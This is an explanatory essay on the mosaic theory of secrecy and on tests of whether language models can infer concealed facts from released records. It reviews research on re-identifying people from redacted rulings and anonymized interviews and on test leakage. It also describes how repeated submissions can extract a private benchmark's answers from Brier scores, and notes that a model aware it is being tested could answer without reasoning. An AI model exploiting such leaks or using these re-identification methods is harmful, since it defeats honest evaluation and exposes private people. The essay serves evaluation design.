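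*Halkin* concerned the government's privilege to keep state secrets out of a lawsuit. Courts soon applied the same reasoning to the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets agencies refuse requests on certain grounds. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* traces it through *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), in which the D.C. Circuit compared each item of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, and the Supreme Court's decision in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The pieces can be very small. In a 2017 case, the State Department argued that an expert on American diplomacy could tell from a gap in an alphabetical list which country belonged there, and the judge agreed. In another case, reported by Lawfare, a judge let the FBI withhold some of its paperwork from processing FOIA requests, because a skilled requester might assemble a mosaic from that too.

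Few critics deny that such inferences are possible. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but observes that people usually offer it as an argument. David Pozen, then a law student, also found the theory "essentially valid" in a *Yale Law Journal* article whose abstract Resource Connection (2005) reproduces. But he wrote that agencies had used it more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in ways that nobody could falsify. The agency typically says that an unnamed adversary could combine the requested record with other unnamed facts to infer a secret. The requester cannot disprove this, and the judge has little way to check it.

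*Black Holes in the Predecisional Universe* (Unredacted, 2014) criticized the CIA for refusing to put its full database of declassified files online for fear of mosaics, which are secrets pieced together from individually harmless documents. Researchers had to travel to the National Archives or a presidential library to search files that the agency had already cleared for release. The CIA put the database online in 2017. If a foreign service has since worked out a secret from it, the public would probably never hear about it.

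The FBI once tried to test the theory. The D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019) recounts that the bureau's director, William Webster, published an article in 1982 about a test called Operation Mosaic. He described how people could combine FOIA releases with one another, or with what they already knew, to expose sources and investigations. The Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), a summary of the lower court's ruling, describes the operation as a "research and public relations effort" of the mid-to-late 1970s. When the researcher Ryan Shapiro requested the files, the FBI told him that the possible matches it had listed were either unrelated or destroyed. The appeals court ruled that the bureau hadn't explained this well enough.

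In 2026 a thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, revived the argument and added AI to it. Seldon summarized the thesis for Homeland Security Today in *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*. Congress wrote FOIA for paper files, but agencies now release large datasets, and AI can combine many releases at once. Requesters don't have to say why they want the records, a rule Simmons calls the "blind requester" principle, so someone could spread a search over many innocent-looking requests. In *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, where she presents the thesis, Simmons goes further than Seldon's summary and says that sophisticated actors are already using lawsuits and bulk requests to reconstruct sensitive law-enforcement databases. She recommends updating the law to address the combining of releases and using AI to check records before they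 are released.

Her main point is sound, because the labor of combining records used to limit what anyone could learn from them, and AI reduces it. This makes mosaic claims more plausible, but doesn't show that any particular claim is true. To test one, an agency could give a model the record it wants to withhold, along with what is already public, and see whether the model finds the secret. A judge could then ask for the result instead of relying on the agency's prediction.

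### Testing releases before publication

Klein recommends much the same exercise. He wants agencies to test proposed releases on models before publishing them, to find redacted text that a model can guess and secrets that it can infer from several releases together. He admits that this gives limited assurance, since the agency has to imitate an adversary without knowing which model the adversary has or which stolen files that model was trained on. To measure how well its own model infers secrets, an agency would also need questions with known answers, so Klein's remedy depends on a private version of the test that his argument seems to count against.

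He also suggests replacing black boxes with short descriptions in square brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies do. Unlike a black box, a phrase such as "a specific document" does not show roughly how much text is missing. The court or committee that wrote the report would draft the descriptions, so readers could trust them more than an intelligence agency's paraphrase. The method works only for new documents.

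Klein opposes a large cut in what the government releases. He considers publishing only what voters need for political decisions and withholding technical detail, but expects officials to label too much as technical. Publishing summaries instead of documents would give adversaries less to train on, but he thinks the public would not trust the summaries. In his view, intelligence agencies depend on public trust, and losing it would do more harm than the added secrecy might prevent.

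### Old secrets and private questions

A tester can reduce the risk by using old secrets. Asking a model about a file the government has already released reveals nothing new, and a model trained on memos from the 1960s learns the habits of officials who have long since retired. But age alone does not make a secret harmless. The Department of Justice guide cites a 1993 ruling that protected cryptographic information from 1934 because it might help hostile parties read other documents encoded in the same way. Mulvey (2026), in *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026*, reports a case in which a woman sought records of her mother's CIA service. The judge accepted that the agency could still withhold them, although two were more than fifty years old. A careful tester would therefore use only records that the government has formally released, and would avoid questions whose answers point to related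 information that is still secret.

Testers can also keep the questions private and publish only the scores. This stops developers from training on the questions, provided the scores don't reveal the answers. Suppose a developer may submit answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and see the average Brier score. The developer first answers 0.5 to every question, which gives an average of 0.25, then changes the first answer to 1 and resubmits. If the true answer is yes, the score for that question falls from 0.25 to 0 and the average drops by 0.0025, but if it is no, the score rises to 1 and the average goes up by 0.0075. Repeating this for all 100 questions would reveal every answer. The tester can prevent this by running the models itself, or by limiting submissions and rounding the scores.

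Keeping the tests private also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions were fair or whether the records answered them. If only governments run such tests, they learn what AI can infer, and everyone else has to trust their account. Pallitto (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, identifies a similar imbalance in the courts, where governments use mosaic arguments both to collect more information and to release less.

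### Publishing answers as hashes

A proposal called hashmarking aims to publish a test without revealing its answers. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a slightly different text gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to calculate the text from the string. Websites use hash functions to check passwords without storing them.

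The proposal was meant for questions about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Experts write questions and hash the answers, then try each other's questions. An auditor compares the hashes, drops any question that too few experts answered or that they disagreed on, and publishes the rest with the hashed answers. A developer can put a question to a model, hash its answer and check whether the result matches the published hash. Before hashing, everyone combines the answer with the text of the question, so that "yes" produces a different hash for each question and an attacker can't reuse a ready-made list of hashes. The answers have to be exact, because "lithium" and "lithium metal" have unrelated hashes.

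The scheme fails when there are few possible answers. An attacker facing a yes-or-no question can hash both words and see which one matches. Designers can make the hash function slow, and one suggested setting takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. At that rate, an attacker facing N equally likely answers needs (N + 1)/2 minutes on average and N at most.

| Kind of answer | Possible answers | Longest search on one core |
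| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| A member state of the United Nations | 193 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| A date within a given ten years | about 3,650 | 2.5 days |
| A whole number below one million | 1,000,000 | 1.9 years |

A thousand cores would finish the last search in under 17 hours. A capable model shortens the work further by listing the most likely answers first. If the right answer is among the first hundred it lists, one core will find it in at most 100 minutes, however many answers are possible.

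Hashing is poorly suited to concealed facts. Once the record is released, an adversary can read it, so hashing only keeps the test file from listing answers beside the questions. Before release, only those who hold the secret know what to hash. If they published the hash of a yes-or-no answer, they would in effect be confirming or denying the secret, which the government refused to do in *Halkin*.

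Hashes are more useful for protecting the *model's* answers. A tester who collects answers before a release may not want to publish a confident guess about a live secret, but if the tester keeps it private, nobody can be sure later that it is the original. The tester can instead add a long random string to the answer, hash the two together, and publish the hash while keeping the string secret. A string of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values, too many to try, so the hash doesn't reveal the answer even if the answer is easy to guess. When the record comes out, the tester publishes the answer and the string, and anyone can check them against the hash.

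### People named in the records

These measures do little to protect the private people who appear in the files. Court exhibits name patients, employees, witnesses and victims, most of whom never chose to be part of a public dispute. The mosaic theory applies to them as well. The Department of Justice guide cites a 2014 case in which a court recognized that separate pieces of information could together identify third parties, and a 2008 ruling that exposing an intelligence source can endanger the source's family even after the source has died. In 1989 the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record, even though the separate entries might be public in courthouses around the country. The justices thought that gathering scattered facts in one place was itself a threat to privacy. A test set also gathers such facts, and its questions prompt a model to infer more.

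Wrong answers can also do harm. If a model gives a 90% chance that a named engineer knew about a defect, the accusation may spread before the unsealed emails clear her. Testers can reduce this risk by asking what companies or ministries did instead of individuals, and by replacing real names with invented ones. But in a well-known case, the remaining details still identify the people. Al Ameen's invented firms avoid the problem, but testers who use real files have to leave out some obvious questions, such as who an anonymous plaintiff is or which employee spoke to the press, because a model that learned to answer them could expose other people in the same position.

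## What models have recovered from redacted and public text so far

Klein's warning depends on language models being able to work out hidden facts, as does the hope that testing them on such facts would measure something useful. Researchers have measured related abilities by masking words in documents, removing names from interviews, inventing companies with secrets, and using real company accounts that later proved wrong. Scores range from under 1% to over 90%, depending mostly on whether the answer was written down somewhere the model could find it.

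### Masked words in court rulings and biographies

Language models almost always fill a blank with something plausible, but their guesses are often wrong. In *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text*, Gusain and Leith (2024) masked the last word of "he was stationed at singapore" and used BART, an early model for repairing damaged text, to restore it. Its first five guesses included Gettysburg and Knox but not Singapore. The general subject of a text was easier to recover. A simple classifier could still reliably tell sports news from business news, or a positive film review from a negative one, when fewer than about 20% of the words were masked. Its accuracy fell to chance only when more than about 80% were masked. However, Gusain and Leith masked words at random rather than picking out the important ones, as a censor would.

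Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, gave a language model other documents to consult. Their system first searches a collection for the 100 documents most relevant to the masked one. For each blank, it picks out the passages most likely to help and gives them to the model, which writes a guess. The system inserts the guess before moving to the next blank. For example, if a ruling says that the applicant lives in a German city but masks its name, a passage about Aachen might supply it.

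They tested the system on 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and 298 medical notes about invented patients. The rulings came from an existing benchmark in which people had masked personal details by hand. For the biographies and medical notes, Charpentier and Lison used software to mask names, places, dates and similar details. The table gives the share of blanks that the smaller of their two language models filled exactly.

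| Documents the system could search | Biographies | Court rulings | Medical notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| General background | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Background and the originals of other masked texts | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| All of these and the original of the text itself | 80% | 66% | 91% |

The paper's best-known result, that a model can recover up to 80% of the masked text, comes from the biographies in the last row. The system could search a set of documents that included the unmasked biography, so it had to find the right page and copy from it. Without that page, it filled at most one blank in ten.

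In the court rulings, which are closer to the proposed test, the system filled 11% of the blanks using general background. Most of its successes were details such as dates and places, which identify a person only in combination. It recovered fewer than 1% of the names, case numbers and other details that identify someone directly. The 11% figure is generous because the background included articles that another language model had written to summarize the same rulings, which would count as leakage in a test on concealed facts.

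The larger model, Mistral, did no better on exact matches in the rulings, at 10.6%. But 47% of its words appeared in the hidden text, a measure that gives partial credit for getting only the year of a date right. Charpentier and Lison also gave a separate program the names of all 127 applicants and asked it to rank them for each ruling. The right name was in the top ten for 28% of the rulings before the system had filled any blanks, and for 32% or 33% after it had filled them from general background. Random ranking would have put the right name in the top ten for 8%.

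*Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) followed up on the same rulings with two versions of a newer model, one of which reasons at length before answering. Charpentier and Lison also had the model fill the blanks in several orders and combined the guesses, giving more weight to those to which the model assigned a higher probability. With general background, the reasoning version filled 15.3% of the blanks exactly and the ordinary version 14.5%. With the original rulings in the collection, the figures were 57.2% and 48.7%. Reasoning therefore helped mainly when the collection contained the answer, and it took about 25 times as long. Both studies used small models, so their results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do.

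Careful masking may also make people harder to identify. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) reports that researchers used language models to try to identify people in well-anonymized Swiss rulings. They found the risk low but thought it might grow.

In all these experiments except the Swiss one, researchers hid text they already had. The European court's rulings are public with the names in them, so a model may have read them in training, as Charpentier and Lison acknowledge. The hidden words were also mostly personal details, and nobody had chosen them to conceal a decision or a program.

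Testers could use real redactions instead. In 2025, the US government released more files on President Kennedy's assassination and restored text it had blacked out in earlier versions. The Belfer Center's *JFK Assassination Records*, a short commentary on the release, notes that the restored country names give a striking picture of how often the United States interfered in elections abroad. A tester could show an older version of a document to a model trained before the release and ask which country the document concerned. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

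### Naming the people in anonymous interviews

A model that can search the web may be able to identify someone whose name has been removed from a text by looking for a person who fits the remaining details, such as an unusual job or a research project. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) describes two attempts to do this with interviews that Anthropic had published after removing the names. One attempt identified the interviewee in 6 of 24 interviews that mentioned specific research projects, and the other identified 9 of 33 scientists. Wen and Li then tried all 1,250 interviews and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Anthropic hasn't said who the interviewees were, so nobody can count how many the models missed.

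Wen and Li built a test with known answers, starting with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a question-and-answer forum on Reddit. They collected facts from web pages those people had linked to, and had a language model write an invented interview with each person about using AI at work. The interviews hinted at the facts but left out names. Human judges could not tell the invented interviews from Anthropic's real ones. The researchers then asked nine models, in fifteen setups, to name each person, and blocked search results from the forum.

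The best five setups named the right person in 47% or 48% of the interviews. Three open-weight models without web search did so in 15% to 28%, relying on their training alone. Lucky guesses account for almost none of these results, because the answer could be anyone. Search helped mainly by finding the person's own pages. When the right person appeared in the search results, the models identified them more than 88% of the time.

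The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to which names were correct. In the six strongest setups with search, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked high or very high confidence. Klein expected human analysts to discard a model's bad guesses, but here the models' own ratings filtered out most of them. The ratings were less useful without search. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash reported very high confidence, it was right 99% of the time with search but only 55% of the time without it. Two other models stayed above 93% without search but were confident much less often. The results without search are more relevant to concealed facts, because no web page can confirm a guess before the record is released.

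Models can identify people from distinctive details even after their names are removed. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) ran 53 of Anthropic's real interviews through standard software that removes names, dates and similar items. Three models with web search still identified between 26 and 40 of the interviewees. When the researchers rewrote the telling details in vaguer terms, the models identified between zero and seven. The researchers had chosen interviews whose subjects an AI agent had already identified, so these figures do not apply to interviews in general.

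Both studies concern people who can be found online. The model has to connect an anonymous text to a public page, and the researchers need that page to check the answer. A secret treaty clause has no such page, so a model good at making these connections could still be poor at inferring the clause.

### What a company's public record reveals

*Reading Is Not Leaking* comes closer to the proposed test, because the public records of its invented firms leave many of the answers unstated. Al Ameen gave each of the sixteen firms a full set of private facts and an 18-month public record that includes registry filings, job advertisements and executive interviews. The questions are ones a competitor or investor might ask, such as whether the firm is preparing to raise money or which supplier it depends on.

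The 128 questions give 2,048 combinations of firm and question, 1,842 of which have a scorable answer. Al Ameen produced the answer key partly with the help of language models. It contains what is true of each firm, whether or not the public record shows it, so the models were told to answer "undetermined" when the evidence was insufficient. They also had to support their answers with exact quotations.

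One of the firms, a financial technology company, shows why the questions are hard. Its finance chief says on a podcast that any company at that stage is always thinking about its balance sheet and options, and that there is nothing to announce. According to the answer key, the company was preparing to raise money. A suspicious reader would have guessed this, but an executive with no such plans could have said the same thing.

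Four language models read each firm's whole public record and answered the questions. In the table, an answer is "quote-backed" if every quotation in it appears in the document cited. Precision is the share of quote-backed answers that were right, leaving out those the scoring program could not settle. The last column counts the correct quote-backed answers whose quotations were enough to establish the answer.

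| Model | Correct answers | Quote-backed answers | Precision of quote-backed answers | Correct and established by the quotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 of 98 | 97 | 73% | 35 of 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 185 of 345 | 204 | 56% | 3 of 98 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 212 of 508 | 397 | 50% | 42 of 156 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 148 of 307 | 233 | 49% | 27 of 90 |

Giving the most common answer to each question without reading anything produced 479 correct answers. The models scored well below that, partly because they often answered "undetermined," which earned no credit even when it was the sensible reply.

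The last column comes from a blind check, in which a judge saw the question, the answer and the cited documents but not the answer key. Many quotations were on the right subject but did not support the answer. In one case, a model answered that a firm was not preparing to raise money and quoted a sentence about the previous year's accounts. Al Ameen attributes the problem to the fact that a language model writes the answer and the quotation together, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the quotation. A tester who accepted quotations as proof of reasoning would therefore overestimate how well these models reason.

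Much of the difficulty came from gaps in the public record. All six systems in the study skipped the same 19 questions, including who ultimately owned the firm, how many months of cash it had left and which company it meant to buy. The models did much better when they could read a fact than when they had to infer it. Al Ameen tested this by adding 64 articles and interviews that stated several hundred of the private facts in ordinary prose, and each model then gave between 199 and 255 more correct answers. Their quotations also improved, establishing 90% of Gemini's correct quote-backed answers and 74% of Mistral's.

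The other two systems were versions of a program that Al Ameen built to answer only through recorded steps, without a language model. Of its answers with a complete chain of evidence, 42 were right, 3 were wrong and 9 could not be settled. It was much more precise than the language models but could answer very few questions this way.

Al Ameen also looked at real companies and found a modern counterpart to the serial numbers on German tanks. Secure websites need certificates, and public logs list the web addresses that have received one. In August 2026 these logs contained 483 numbered addresses for Foundry, a platform made by the software company Palantir, up from 38 in October 2023. If each address stands for one installation, these counts can be used to estimate how many installations there are and how fast the number is growing. Palantir has not published a figure to check this estimate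 against. Companies can also make such estimates less reliable. In a case Al Ameen cites, investors were estimating a retailer's sales from its order numbers until the retailer began skipping numbers. The investors' side then detected the skipping through timed counts.

Because the sixteen firms are invented, the study cannot show how often real secrets leave usable clues. Whoever writes a fictional firm's public record determines, deliberately or not, how much it reveals about the concealed facts. In a test against released records, the clues would come from what the company actually did.

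### Fictional terrorist plots

Intelligence instructors also invent cases, and researchers have used some of these exercises to test language models. In *Sign of the Crescent*, the analyst gets 41 short reports, of which 25 contain clues to a plan by al-Qaeda operatives and 16 are irrelevant. The plan is for three simultaneous attacks, on a ship bound for Boston, an Amtrak train and the New York Stock Exchange. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, on this exercise and two similar ones.

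The models summarized the reports but did not identify the plot. One summary mentioned two men, radioactive traces in their truck and in a storage unit, and a container ship, the Holland Queen, due in Boston on April 29. It did not suggest the solution, that the ship might be carrying a radioactive bomb. GPT-4 did no better than smaller models. Some clues also required outside knowledge. For example, the reports mention Amtrak's train 19 in one place and "Crescent" in another, and a reader has to know that the Crescent is that train.

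Yousuf and colleagues then built a system that read the reports in order, kept notes on each line of inquiry and merged those that seemed related. This made the models better at telling relevant reports from irrelevant ones. They scored 0.81 out of 1 on the *Crescent* reports, compared with 0.65 for a standard method that groups similar documents without a language model. But the models still did not infer what the plotters intended.

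The written answers were also difficult to score. The researchers used a program that measures similarity of meaning to compare a model's account of *Atlantic Storm*, another of the exercises, with the official solution. The account scored 0.81, but it also scored 0.80 against the solution to *Crescent*, which involves a different plot. Comparing whole narratives this way rewards a model for writing about terrorism in the right style, a problem that narrow questions with recorded answers avoid.

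The models that failed were from 2023 and 2024. Yousuf and colleagues also reported that early trials of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, showed substantial improvement. No full results for a current model on these exercises seem to have been published since.

The newest related study, *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty, 2026), also used GPT-4, which was three years old by then. GPT-4 received ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot, apparently adapted from *Crescent* with the names changed. The official solution contained 15 hypotheses. GPT-4 proposed 10 of them, 6 in full detail, while a group of untrained online workers had proposed 4, all in full detail. The workers collected more of the evidence, finding 17 of the key facts to GPT-4's 6. When GPT-4 had to work through the documents step by step, it found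 9 facts but only 3 of the hypotheses. A model that proposes many hypotheses from little evidence will find more hidden plots but also propose more that don't exist, and the study did not measure how often GPT-4 proposed false ones.

Exercises such as *Crescent* include enough clues to make the solution reachable. Analysts working on a real secret don't know whether their reports contain the answer, or whether there is a plot at all. Instructors and competition organizers have also used *Crescent* widely, so its solution is not secret in the way that the contents of an unopened file are.

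### Company accounts that later proved wrong

The closest tests with real later records come from corporate accounting. When a company misstates its profits, corrected accounts or an enforcement notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission may reveal it years later. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) matches such notices to the companies' original filings and builds three tasks from them.

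In the first task, a model sees the original figures, the corrected figures and management's explanation for a change in results, and has to say whether the explanation was misleading. In the second, it reads a passage from the original filing and has to judge whether the passage would mislead investors. For example, a company might credit its growth to strong demand when it has really been recording sales too early. In the third, the model reads a description of the misconduct and names the type of fraud. Only the second task resembles the proposed test, because the other two give the model much of what the later records revealed.

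GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models struggled with the benchmark. Some of the cases date from before 2009, so they may have appeared in the models' training data. Every case comes from an enforcement action, so the benchmark leaves out companies that looked suspicious but turned out to be honest.

*EDINET-Bench* (2025), a Japanese benchmark, compared language models with ordinary statistical methods at detecting accounting fraud from company filings. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was only slightly better than logistic regression, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, beat both. Most of the language models did better when given the text of the filings as well as the figures, so the text contained some useful signs of fraud.

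*Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) found that adding transcripts of earnings calls to public information about firms gave no detectable improvement in ranking them by their risk of a restatement, a correction to accounts already published. Executives present results and answer analysts' questions on these calls, so the transcripts could have helped if executives gave away their worries when pressed. The model did nearly as well with just a firm's name as with the full transcript, and masking the name did not stop it from recognizing the firm. Restatements are also an imperfect record of concealment, since some correct honest mistakes that nobody had noticed at the time of the call.

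Quarterly results, like Anthropic's in the worked example, are a cleaner case. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) had language models make trading decisions just before companies announced their results, using only information that was public by then, and measured the returns after costs. The researchers ran each decision twice, once with the company named and once with its identity hidden, and compared events from before and after each model's training cutoff. The only advantage they found came from what the models had memorized. Returns are a rough measure of inference, however, because a share price can fall on good results if investors expected better.

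## Can the answers be kept from the model?

If memory can explain a model's whole advantage in a trading test, a tester who uses public records has to show that the model didn't remember the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) doubt that forecasting researchers have managed this. Some studies had concluded that language models forecast about as well as people. Most such studies use pastcasting, which means asking about events whose outcomes are already known, because waiting for future outcomes can take months or years. Paleka and colleagues found several ways in which later information can reach the model. They admit they can't prove that the published scores are too high, and that some of the flaws might not change how the models rank. But they think nobody should trust a score when the model could have reached the answers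 without forecasting them.

A modest amount of leakage is enough to mislead. Suppose that a model already has the answers to 20% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right by reasoning. Its score is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68.

A model with a true success rate of 60% that scores 68% because some answers leaked would rank above a model with a true rate of 65% and no leaked answers. The tester can't calculate the true rate from the 68% score without knowing what share of the answers leaked. If the share were 10%, the true rate would be about 64%, and if it were 30%, the true rate would be about 54%.

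Brier scores are just as easy to distort. The best model in the study by Turtel and colleagues scored 0.165, against 0.204 for always stating the base rate. A model with no forecasting ability would have scored 0.163 if it had memorized a fifth of the answers and stated the base rate for the rest.

Nor does the model need the full answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* treats a partial leak as a pull towards the truth. Let h be the probability the model would have given honestly, y the answer (1 or 0) and w the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. The model then states

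p = (1 − w)h + wy,

and its Brier score is (1 − w)²(h − y)². A pull of one half therefore removes three-quarters of the penalty. If a secret agreement exists and the honest probability was 0.2, the honest score is 0.64. A faint memory that moves the answer to 0.6 cuts the score to 0.16. The gain is largest where the honest answer was furthest from the truth, so leakage does most to inflate scores on surprising secrets.

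### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users that a model may be out of date, not to guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, which can differ between data sources within the same model.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the words of each version. The version that a model predicts best shows how current its knowledge of Wikipedia is. The RedPajama models were trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but they predicted the versions from 2019 best. The researchers searched the training collections and found two causes. Recent web crawls contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates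 misses copies with small differences, so old versions can outnumber the new one. Another model, FalconRW, had learned Wikipedia text even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's site, because other sites had copied the articles. Similarly, a developer who excluded an archive's website from the training data could still let in a released file that other sites had copied.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for models' cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. They then used a statistical method to find when the answers suddenly got worse.

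| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Dates at which answers got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

When a model has two cutoff dates, Pęzik and colleagues suspect that its developer trained it in stages, with less coverage of the later period. Asking models for their cutoffs does not help. Grok-4's answer was November 2023, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021.

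If a model's training data ends before its stated cutoff, the test suffers little, though the model will lack some background. The greater risk is that the model knows something from after the stated cutoff, which an average score can hide. GPT-OSS-120B's average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.72 to 0.19 for the period after September 2023. Lucky guesses may explain why it didn't fall to zero, but a model that has read almost nothing about a period may still have read an article that contains the answer.

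A model's denial that it knows about an event is also weak evidence that it doesn't. GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, told Paleka and colleagues that it knew of no meeting that year between President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of the meeting, November 15. Officials didn't announce the meeting until November 8, after the stated cutoff, but newspapers had discussed a November visit in October, so the model could have guessed.

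A model's release date is a safer limit, since the model can't have trained on anything later. The tester then has to watch only for instructions the developer adds afterwards. Users reported that the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's training data stopped in November 2024. A cautious tester would therefore use only records released after the model, which leaves even fewer usable items.

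### Secrets that came out before the record

Even a precisely known training cutoff doesn't help if the secret was published before its official release. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* printed the German-Soviet protocol in May 1946, two years before it was officially released. A model trained on everything up to 1947 would satisfy every rule based on the official release date, but its training data could still include the newspaper's account. Memoirs can cause the same problem. In 1974 a former British intelligence officer revealed to a wide public in a memoir that Britain had read Germany's coded messages during the war. The archives only began to open the decrypted texts three years later.

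A model can fairly use a rumor that a newspaper printed before the packet closed, because the rumor was part of the public evidence and a good analyst would have weighed it. The mistake is to credit the model with an inference when it had only read the rumor. Someone therefore has to search the press and memoirs for each item. If a reliable source had already published the answer, the item no longer concerns a concealed fact. If there was only a rumor, the rumor belongs in the packet.

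Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, show how to look for early signs of an outcome. They asked GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 1, 2023, to referee papers from the 2024 finance conferences. Papers that it scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a leading journal within two years. Every publication came after the cutoff, the earliest on October 28, 2023. But an author's website might have mentioned before the cutoff that a journal had asked for a revision, which is often a step towards acceptance. Editors and authors know about revision requests and acceptances before the public does, so this case is similar to one involving a concealed fact.

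Lu and colleagues asked the model in a fresh session, without the papers' text, whether each of the 276 papers had been published. It said it didn't know for 96% of them when given the title, and for 90% when also given the authors' names. With the names, it said that 10.4% of the unpublished papers had been published, but only 7.4% of the published ones, so its claims look like guesses. Adjusting for these claims barely changed how well its scores predicted publication.

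The researchers also checked the dates by hand whenever the model named the right journal. They dropped one paper because its authors had submitted it in May 2023, early enough that news of a revision could have got out. When they repeated the study with GPT-5, which has a later cutoff, they dropped two more.

A tester could ask a model the same direct question about every secret without giving it the packet. This takes almost no effort and would catch cases where the model simply recalls the answer. It would miss hints too faint for the model to state, which can still raise its score considerably, as the partial-pull arithmetic shows.

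### Search results and edited pages

Letting the model search the web can also expose it to the answers. Search engines can limit results to pages dated before a given day, but website owners edit pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One page, dated January 14, mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

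Correctly dated pages can also reveal an answer, because today's search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the results were full of American politics, an association that dates from the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* that engines rank pages by clicks, links and later judgments of importance, none of which existed on the earlier date. They reviewed 164 papers on financial uses of language models and found that only 26.8% acknowledged the risk of using later information.

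The effect could be strong for a released secret. For example, an archive might open a file on a weapons laboratory hidden in a small town. Before the release, a search for the town returns hotels and bus timetables. Afterwards, readers of the file link to old planning notices for the site, and the same search may rank those notices first. The ranking would then hint at the laboratory, even if every page was genuine and a filter admitted only pages from before the release.

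Financial databases have a similar defect. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, drastically restated its earnings for the previous few years, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer show the original figures. Testing whether a model could have detected that Enron's accounts were false requires those original figures, because they were the evidence investors had.

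Deleting every page that mentions the outcome only partly solves the problem, because it can make the model look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a page may have originally said something misleading, which its owner later corrected. Someone working at the time would have read the misleading version, but the filter removes the page, so the model can't be misled by it.

A fixed evidence packet avoids most of these problems, provided the tester builds it from archived copies that show each page as it was on a given day. Kong and colleagues recommend such copies for financial tests. But someone who assembles the packet after reading the released file may, like the search engine, include an obscure planning notice because it turned out to matter. The tester can guard against this by choosing documents by a rule, such as including every company filing and every article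 from two named newspapers in the preceding year. The packet will then contain much irrelevant material, as the documents available to a real analyst do.

### Questions written with the answer in hand

Questions written after the outcome is known can also give away their answers. Researchers have used language models to turn news articles into forecasting questions, worded as if they had been asked before the events. Paleka and colleagues quote one about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened, so the answer is yes. They estimate, somewhat subjectively, that more than 90% of the questions in the same collection are this specific.

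To measure how much the wording revealed the answers, researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the questions alone. It saw no news and couldn't have known the events, yet it got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would have given 50%. On questions that people had written in advance for the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it scored 55% and 59%. A tester could run the same check on questions about secrets. If a small model does well from the wording alone, the tester should rewrite the questions or have someone who hasn't seen the file do it.

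Logical leakage, as Paleka and colleagues call it, can occur even when a question's wording gives no hint of the answer. They imagine a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer immediately. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could have confirmed a no.

A released file can give away the answer in the same way. Suppose a tester in 2027 asks whether a government signed a secret agreement in 1985 to store another country's nuclear weapons. The tester knows the answer because an archive has just released the signed agreement. If there had been no agreement, the archive would have had nothing to release, and the tester could not have scored the question. A model that detects that it is being tested can therefore answer yes without reading the packet.

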